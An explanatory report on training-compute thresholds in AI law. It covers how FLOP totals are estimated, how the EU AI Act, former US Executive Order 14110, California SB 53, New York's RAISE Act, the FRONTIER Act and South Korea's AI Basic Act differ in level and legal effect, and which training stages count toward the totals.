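# Common compute metrics and thresholds for AI across jurisdictions

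## What a compute threshold is and what it measures

A compute threshold is an amount or speed of computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model, chip or data centre. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US developers to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, calls the order the first living example of such a threshold. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the idea had already spread. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California and New York both use 10^26, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*. US export controls apply a related idea to hardware, using a rating of chip speed to help determine which processors companies may sell abroad.

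Engineers use "compute" to mean either the chips and the buildings that house them or the amount of arithmetic a job takes. Thresholds for models are based on the amount of arithmetic.

### Operations, parameters and training runs

Compute is counted in single operations, each one addition or one multiplication. AI chips mostly work on floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form similar to scientific notation, such as 6.02 × 10^23, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Adding or multiplying two of them is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Legal definitions can be broader. Article 3 of the EU AI Act covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", while the usual estimates leave out assignments, which only store a value. California's law also counts operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not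 avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic.

For the purposes of these laws, a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. The training data for a language model is mostly text, which software splits into tokens, each a word or part of one. During training, the computer runs text through the model and compares the model's prediction of each next token with the token that actually follows. It then works backwards through the model, shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of tokens, these small corrections produce a usable model.

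The procedure largely fixes the arithmetic bill. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, and in about twice that work on the way back, which makes six operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the resulting rule of thumb, for large language models in which every parameter handles every token:

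C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 500 times as much. A large model trained on little data and a small model trained on a lot of data can reach the same total. The Commission considers this an advantage, because one threshold can replace separate limits on model size and data.

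Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training on huge and varied data produces a general base model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training refines the base model with further examples of a chosen kind (fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

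A finished model also uses compute each time it produces an answer, which is called inference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a popular model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. However, *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the existing regimes for models, found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference. Training compute in this sense means the total number of operations used to produce a model, under a stated rule about which activities count.

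### A total and a speed

FLOP measures the total number of operations performed, while FLOP/s measures the number performed per second. FLOP/s is used for the speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. The two are related in the same way as the distance a car has covered and its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

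People often confuse total operations with operations per second, partly because "FLOPs" can be read as either. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's client note, describes the EU's training total as a number of "floating point operations per second". Taken literally, 10^25 operations per second would require a machine with about ten billion Nvidia H100s, the chip commonly used as a yardstick in this field. Some rules do concern speed, which adds to the confusion. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for total operations for models and a separate speed threshold for computing clusters.

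To get from a speed to a total, one needs the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and their utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The Commission's formula multiplies the four:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. Turned round, the formula shows how much hardware a threshold represents. An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits. At 40% utilisation:

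- One chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second.
- A total of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
- Dividing by 3,600 gives about 7 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip allocated to the task for one hour.
- With 10,000 chips, that is about 700 hours, or 29 days.

The training time depends on the assumed chip utilisation. At 50%, the figure the Commission uses in its examples, a run of 10^25 operations needs 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over 23 days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 operations would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time.

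Existing models fall on both sides of these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Many of the figures are rough because developers often publish neither the model's size nor the hardware used. In some of those cases, Epoch infers compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

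### Why governments chose computation

A regulator who wants to identify the most advanced models has to do so before anyone knows exactly what those models can do. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is better for this purpose than the other available measures, and much of their argument is practical.

A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before a large run begins, because it has to choose the size of the model, the data and the chips by then. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a developer would typically know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts. Testing a model's abilities, by contrast, requires a model that already exists.

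Computation on this scale is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and all experiments before the final run. They assume a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic. Seven million chip-hours at that price would cost nearly $13 million, so their estimate must also assume that each chip performs more operations per hour than in the calculation above.

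Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in known buildings with identifiable owners. Many developers rent the chips, and a cloud company can tell how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the training data or the model's design. Training compute is therefore one of the few facts about a model that someone other than the developer can check, at least in principle.

A compute threshold would be of little use if training compute had nothing to do with what models can do. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. As compute rises, along with parameters and data, loss falls fairly smoothly, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can in turn do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail. Each of these correlations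 (compute with loss, loss with capability, capability with risk) is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They want a threshold to act as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and they compare it to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose.

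*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind this rationale and considers all of them problematic: that someone can reliably measure or report total compute, that the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so as the technology changes.

### Counting rule, level and legal effect

A developer needs to know a compute threshold's counting rule, level and legal effect. The counting rule determines which operations count towards the total. The level is the number itself, and is the only part given by a statement such as "the threshold is 10^26". The legal effect is what happens to a developer whose model exceeds that level, which might be a duty to report, a presumption that the developer can contest, a licence requirement or a ban. Heim and Koessler make a similar distinction when they tell policymakers to choose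 a metric, a threshold and a set of requirements as separate steps.

Disputes about where to set the threshold get most of the public attention. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US safety cut-off of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the figure is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and could burden smaller developers while helping their richer competitors. Two governments could agree on a number and still disagree about which models it covers.

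Suppose two countries both set a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The other also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as California does. A developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, which is four fifths of its total, and the rest for post-training. (Erben and colleagues report about that split for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.) The total is then about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model is below the threshold in the first country and above it in the second, even though the developer has given both governments accurate figures.

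No agreed standard resolves the ambiguity, which already causes problems outside the law. In early December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Its most powerful models could still have used more. It took a separate clarification on Twitter to establish that the figure included reinforcement learning, as the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For a company whose models are close to a legal threshold, whether reinforcement learning counts could determine whether the law applies.

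The legal effect of a single threshold can vary just as widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the limits in several proposed international agreements, three of which use 10^25 FLOP. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues prohibits training above this level. Those by Miotti and by Aguirre allow training above 10^25 FLOP under licensing or monitoring, but prohibit it from 10^27.

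## What the European, American and other thresholds legally do

Enacted laws differ in legal effect as widely as the treaty proposals do. Suppose a developer has just trained a general-purpose language model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. In the EU, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it can then argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class. In California, it must publish a report when it releases the model, regardless of the model's capabilities. South Korea's safety duties apply only if the model meets two further conditions. The US federal order of 2023, which is no longer in force, would have required the developer to report to the Commerce Department.

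### Four legal effects

A compute threshold can work in four ways:

- As a presumption, it leads to a legal conclusion that holds unless the developer shows that it is wrong for this model. The EU's 10^25 is a presumption.
- As a reporting duty, it obliges the developer to give the government information, with no further consequence for the model. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 in this way.
- As a scope condition, it determines whether a law's duties apply to a developer at all, often in combination with a test of revenue or risk. California, New York and South Korea use 10^26 as a scope condition, and so would the main federal bill in Congress.
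- As a prohibition, it makes training above the number illegal. Several proposed treaties contain such a ban, but none of the laws described below does.

These effects can overlap. A Californian developer above the 10^26 threshold must also send reports to the state, but only because crossing the threshold brings it under a law that imposes several duties. A developer can dispute whether a presumption should hold for its particular model, but it can challenge a pure scope condition only by disputing the compute calculation.

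### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's compute threshold is only one step in a longer classification, which begins with whether a model is "general-purpose". The Act defines such a model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but gives no compute figure. Under an indicative criterion in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained with about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, falls just short of the compute figure.

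The 10^23 FLOP criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 10^23 could still qualify if it were general enough. Smaller, more efficient variants of a large model also qualify if the larger model did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law-firm summary. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so their 10^23 figure has less legal weight than the 10^25 figure in the Act itself.

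Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The 10^25 FLOP threshold concerns a smaller class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents.

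Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The legal test is therefore capability, but the article's second paragraph presumes that a model meets it when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

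#### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they may know this before training begins. If they typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts, as Erben and colleagues suggest, the notification could be due at about the time the main run begins, well before there is a model to test.

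With the notification, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, but the provider bears the burden of proof. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the arguments must concern the model's capabilities. Results on standard tests that lag well behind those of the leading models would be relevant evidence, while a small number of customers would not. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

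This rebuttal probably becomes easier for developers of models just above the threshold as the leading models improve. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most capable models in early 2023. A developer using the same amount of compute in late 2026 would be using about a fiftieth of the 10^27 FLOP that David Sacks attributes to leading models. Better training methods would make the new model more capable than GPT-4 was, but the developer could reasonably argue that it does not match the most capable models. Because of the presumption, the developer would still have to submit a notification, assemble the evidence and wait for a decision.

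#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

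The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through tasks in several steps. A provider must wait at least six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reconsider it.

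Staying below 10^25 is therefore not a complete safe harbour for a European developer. The Commission can still act, but it has to find the model itself and justify its decision, whereas a developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission.

#### Changing the number

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, left the figure of 10^25 unchanged in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026.

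The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new act of parliament. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when amendments are necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and can extend that period by three more. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold. It may also add benchmarks and other indicators, so compute could become one test among several.

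### The US federal reporting rules of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 had the narrower purpose of obtaining information about models with possible military or security uses, which it called dual-use foundation models. For this, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the order required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and for any model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23.

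The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised biological models are far smaller than leading language models, and a model that can help design a pathogen may be dangerous even if it can do little else. The EU uses the same number to help identify general-purpose models, whereas the American threshold picked out specialised models for security reporting.

A company above either level had to report on its current and planned training, its measures to prevent theft, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. A company that reported fully could train and release the model without waiting for permission, whatever the reports contained.

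In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and it never became final. No general federal duty to report on large training runs has replaced it. The 10^26 threshold remains in state law and, less directly, in South Korea.

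### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first tried to use the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that exceeded this threshold and cost more than $100 million to produce. Critics objected that a definition that could not incorporate other metrics would become outdated. They expected it to eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

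SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the compute figure but replaced the cost of the individual model with the size of the company as a criterion. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the two resulting tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" also has gross revenue above $500 million a year, including its affiliates' revenue.

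Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys a frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using their models internally.

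The revenue test also affects enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A start-up with a model above 10^26 FLOP but little revenue therefore has legal duties that are only weakly enforced. In practice, the $500 million revenue threshold matters more for such a company than the compute threshold.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of agreed amendments. The amendments followed in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's law. Gluck finds the two laws' definitions of frontier model and large developer identical, except that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state and exempts universities engaged in academic research. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours.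 Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also added a registration requirement. According to Gluck, a large frontier developer must keep an up-to-date disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, and may not build, release or run a frontier model without one. Of the enacted American rules described here, this comes closest to a prohibition above a compute threshold. The requirement is mild, since the statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and the department does not assess whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day and owes its share of the programme's running costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

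Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as based on the New York and California laws, which suggests that it uses the same compute test. By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, counted all three laws as enacted. KPMG thinks this convergence could create a de facto national standard, but warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws.

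The states differ in how they can update their definitions. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York lets its regulator make rules on implementation directly. Neither state has a standing requirement like the EU's to keep the compute threshold in line with the state of the art.

### The federal bills of 2026

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed replacing the state laws with a federal one. Their first text, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the plan as federalising SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

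The draft relied heavily on company size. It defined large developers as those with revenue above $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also included a revenue threshold in its definition of an ordinary frontier developer, which the states do not. This would have exempted small companies even from the lighter duties that California imposes on them.

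In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed it with a formal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill returns to compute for its basic definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The July text prints the figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. This is an obvious misprint for 10^26, but a statute would need the exponent.

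Above that line the bill sorts developers by money, over the preceding 36 months and together with their affiliates:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It has to publish a risk framework and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A verification organisation licensed by the government also has to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

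Spending counts however the company treats it in its accounts. But the bill requires a company to meet both the spending and revenue conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold $40 million worth of services would stay in the lowest tier. A laboratory with no product could remain there indefinitely. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, may therefore be too optimistic about the spending rule. It welcomes the rule for bringing in laboratories with modest revenue and enormous budgets, and suggests that it could reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, the secretive company founded by Ilya Sutskever.

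Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. The same clause would require the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. These instructions can conflict, because more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. That is a reason to lower a threshold, which only Congress could do. The likely justification for the one-way rule is predictability, since a company below a threshold would know that a regulator could not lower the threshold to cover it. In the EU, the Commission can move the threshold in either direction, but the legislature can veto the change.

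Neither text is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, with six sponsors from both parties, to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that left committee over the summer had reached the House floor. By the end of November, the threshold level was also in dispute, with Sacks attacking a proposed federal cut-off of 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the July bill.

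### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The Act imposes safety duties on "high-performance AI" and leaves the compute threshold to secondary rules. The ministry's notice for the decree sets it at a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley.

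South Korea's compute threshold is best understood as a necessary condition. Cooley's summary makes it sound sufficient by itself, but fuller descriptions agree that other criteria also apply. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a system must exceed the compute level, use cutting-edge technology and present a level of risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* also states that a model must meet all the criteria, although it mistakenly gives the compute level in operations per second. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* traces the extra conditions to a draft safety notice accompanying the decree, which combined the compute figure with criteria based on risk. In the EU, by contrast, crossing the threshold is enough to start the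 process, and the developer has to make the case for being excluded.

An operator of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system and report on these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can order an operator to correct or suspend a violation. An operator that ignores a corrective order can face a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for any company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, so the power to suspend is the more serious sanction. CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* reports that the government planned a grace period of at least a year without investigations or penalties, which would postpone any enforcement into 2027.

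The ministry took the number from the United States. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the standard reflected a US national security memorandum and was less strict than the European one. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the choice as part of a deliberate effort to regulate as few companies as possible. The government gave this view some support when it said at the time that no model in the world met the standard, although it expected some to soon. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, released seven months earlier, suggests that at least one model had already passed the compute part of the test.

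### The thresholds side by side

| Instrument | Number | Unit as worded | Who is covered | Effect | How it can be changed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Floating point operations | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities | Delegated act, up or down | In force |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 | FLOP | Developers of models that generate text, speech, images or video | Indicative criterion for "general-purpose" | Commission revises its guidance | In use |
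| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Integer or floating-point operations | Companies developing dual-use foundation models | Reporting duty | Commerce Department sets new conditions | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposed rule | More than 10^26 | Computational operations | US companies training such a model or planning to | Quarterly reporting duty | Further rulemaking | Never final |
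| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Frontier developers, with a higher tier above $500 million revenue | Scope condition | Legislature, on a department's advice | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | As in California, with a link to New York | Scope condition, plus a filing requirement for large developers | Legislature; regulator makes implementing rules | Enacted, effective January 2027 |
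| Illinois SB 315 | Probably 10^26, following the two laws above | As in those laws, probably | Developers of large frontier models | Scope condition | Legislature | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Revenue above $500 million for large developers | US dollars | Frontier developers | Scope condition | Still a draft | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Frontier developers, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Scope condition | Regulator may only raise it | Bill, not enacted |
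| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | Cumulative floating-point operations | Operators of systems that also meet technology and risk criteria | Scope condition | Government amends the secondary rules | In force, reported grace period |

### Regulation without a compute threshold

Compute is the most common way for laws to define frontier models, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, but many AI rules apply to systems based on what they do. The EU and South Korea each have both kinds of rule in the same statute. Korea's "high-impact" category covers AI used in areas such as energy supply, healthcare, recruitment and loan assessment. Even a small program that ranks job applicants can fall within it, because the category depends on how a system is used and not on its training compute.

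Japan, the United Kingdom and China have no compute threshold for AI models in statute. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mostly a framework for government policy. It contains no fines, but it allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then issue guidance. Investigations therefore begin after a complaint or an incident. This avoids disputes about how to count operations, but the government gets no systematic warning before a company trains an unusually powerful model.

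The United Kingdom leaves AI mainly to existing regulators, which apply the laws of their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator handles medical devices containing AI, and the data protection authority handles misuse of personal data. For the most advanced models, the government relies on the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models by agreement with their developers. The institute can choose which models to examine based on what it knows about their abilities, regardless of their size. The weakness of this approach is that developers can decline to take part.

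China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A small chatbot with a public website can therefore need a filing, while a much larger model that a company uses only internally does not. Under California's law, by contrast, duties can begin when a developer starts a training run and extend to models that the public never sees. China has no statutory compute threshold, and the American ones are in state laws or in bills that Congress has not passed, so the two countries could not simply base a shared limit on training compute on their existing national laws.

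## Which computation counts toward a training total

Deciding what counts toward a training total was easy when nearly all the computation went into one long pre-training run. Developers now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data. They reuse parts of older models and abandon runs that go badly. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the former US federal order differ in which of these activities they cover.

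### What each text includes

Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training but does not specify which stages count. Recital 111, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, includes computation that is meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

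Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which put the recital into practice, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly, so it gives examples of what to include and exclude.

This broad rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For models below that threshold, including those near the 10^23 criterion for "general-purpose", the guidelines count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^22 FLOP on updating a small model and 4 × 10^22 on generating private training data for it. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23, but only the 8 × 10^22 counts, so the model falls below the 10^23 criterion. The law firm Mayer Brown's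 *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.

Executive Order 14110 was much less specific. It applied to models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, without listing which activities counted toward that total. SB 53 falls between the two in specificity. Its total, like that in New York's law, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

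In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for techniques that improve a model without adding much to its training total under the executive order and the AI Act. The Commission has since published guidelines that fill some of the gaps they found in the European rules.

| Activity | EU recital and guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
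|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, because it updates parameters | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
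| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Need not count if only lessons carry over | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Need not count if purely diagnostic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Modification by a second company | Separate test, based on a third of the original compute | Material modifications count, but it is unclear toward whose total | Not mentioned |

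### Pre-training and fine-tuning

All three texts count pre-training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later does to it, including training after release, is part of the same model, so the provider should keep adding to the model's compute total after release. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the 10^25 threshold if later updates added 2 × 10^24. The guidelines seem to go further than Recital 111, whose wording covers only compute used before deployment. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the difference.

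Fine-tuning on selected examples usually adds little to the training total. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, about 1% of pre-training compute, although they had to guess how many examples Meta used in each training step.

Pistillo and Villalobos could not tell whether fine-tuning counted under the executive order. They reported that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance over pre-training by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore recommended that the United States count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of that compute. This would spare developers from tracking small adjustments, but it would create a jump in the counted total at the cut-off. For a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, fine-tuning worth 14% of that amount would leave the total at 9 × 10^25,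 while 16% would raise it to 1.04 × 10^26. The EU and California avoid this jump by counting all of the developer's fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning

Compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count because only part of the work changes the model. The model first produces many attempts at a task. Software then scores them, sometimes using a second model called a reward model. Producing the attempts takes only forward passes, the same calculations the model does when it answers a user. Adjusting the parameters to favour high-scoring attempts also requires backward passes.

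SB 53 names reinforcement learning but does not separate its steps. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to adjust the model clearly counts. The compute used to generate the model's attempts very probably counts too, since the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble the private synthetic data that the guidelines include. The compute used to train a reward model need not count, and the guidelines do not mention the compute used to run it.

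How a rule treats the attempts a model makes during training can determine almost the entire total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of this computation.

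For such cases, Erben and colleagues propose counting computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's self-play meets the second condition because the positions it generated suited its level of play at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

Other forms of post-training use so little compute that counting them would barely change a model's training total. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's original training compute. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

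### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written, such as worked solutions or rephrased web pages. Recital 111 explicitly names its generation, so the Commission's guidelines include it. Under the guidelines, a provider counts the forward passes that produced the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes rejected output. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute used to produce all 100.

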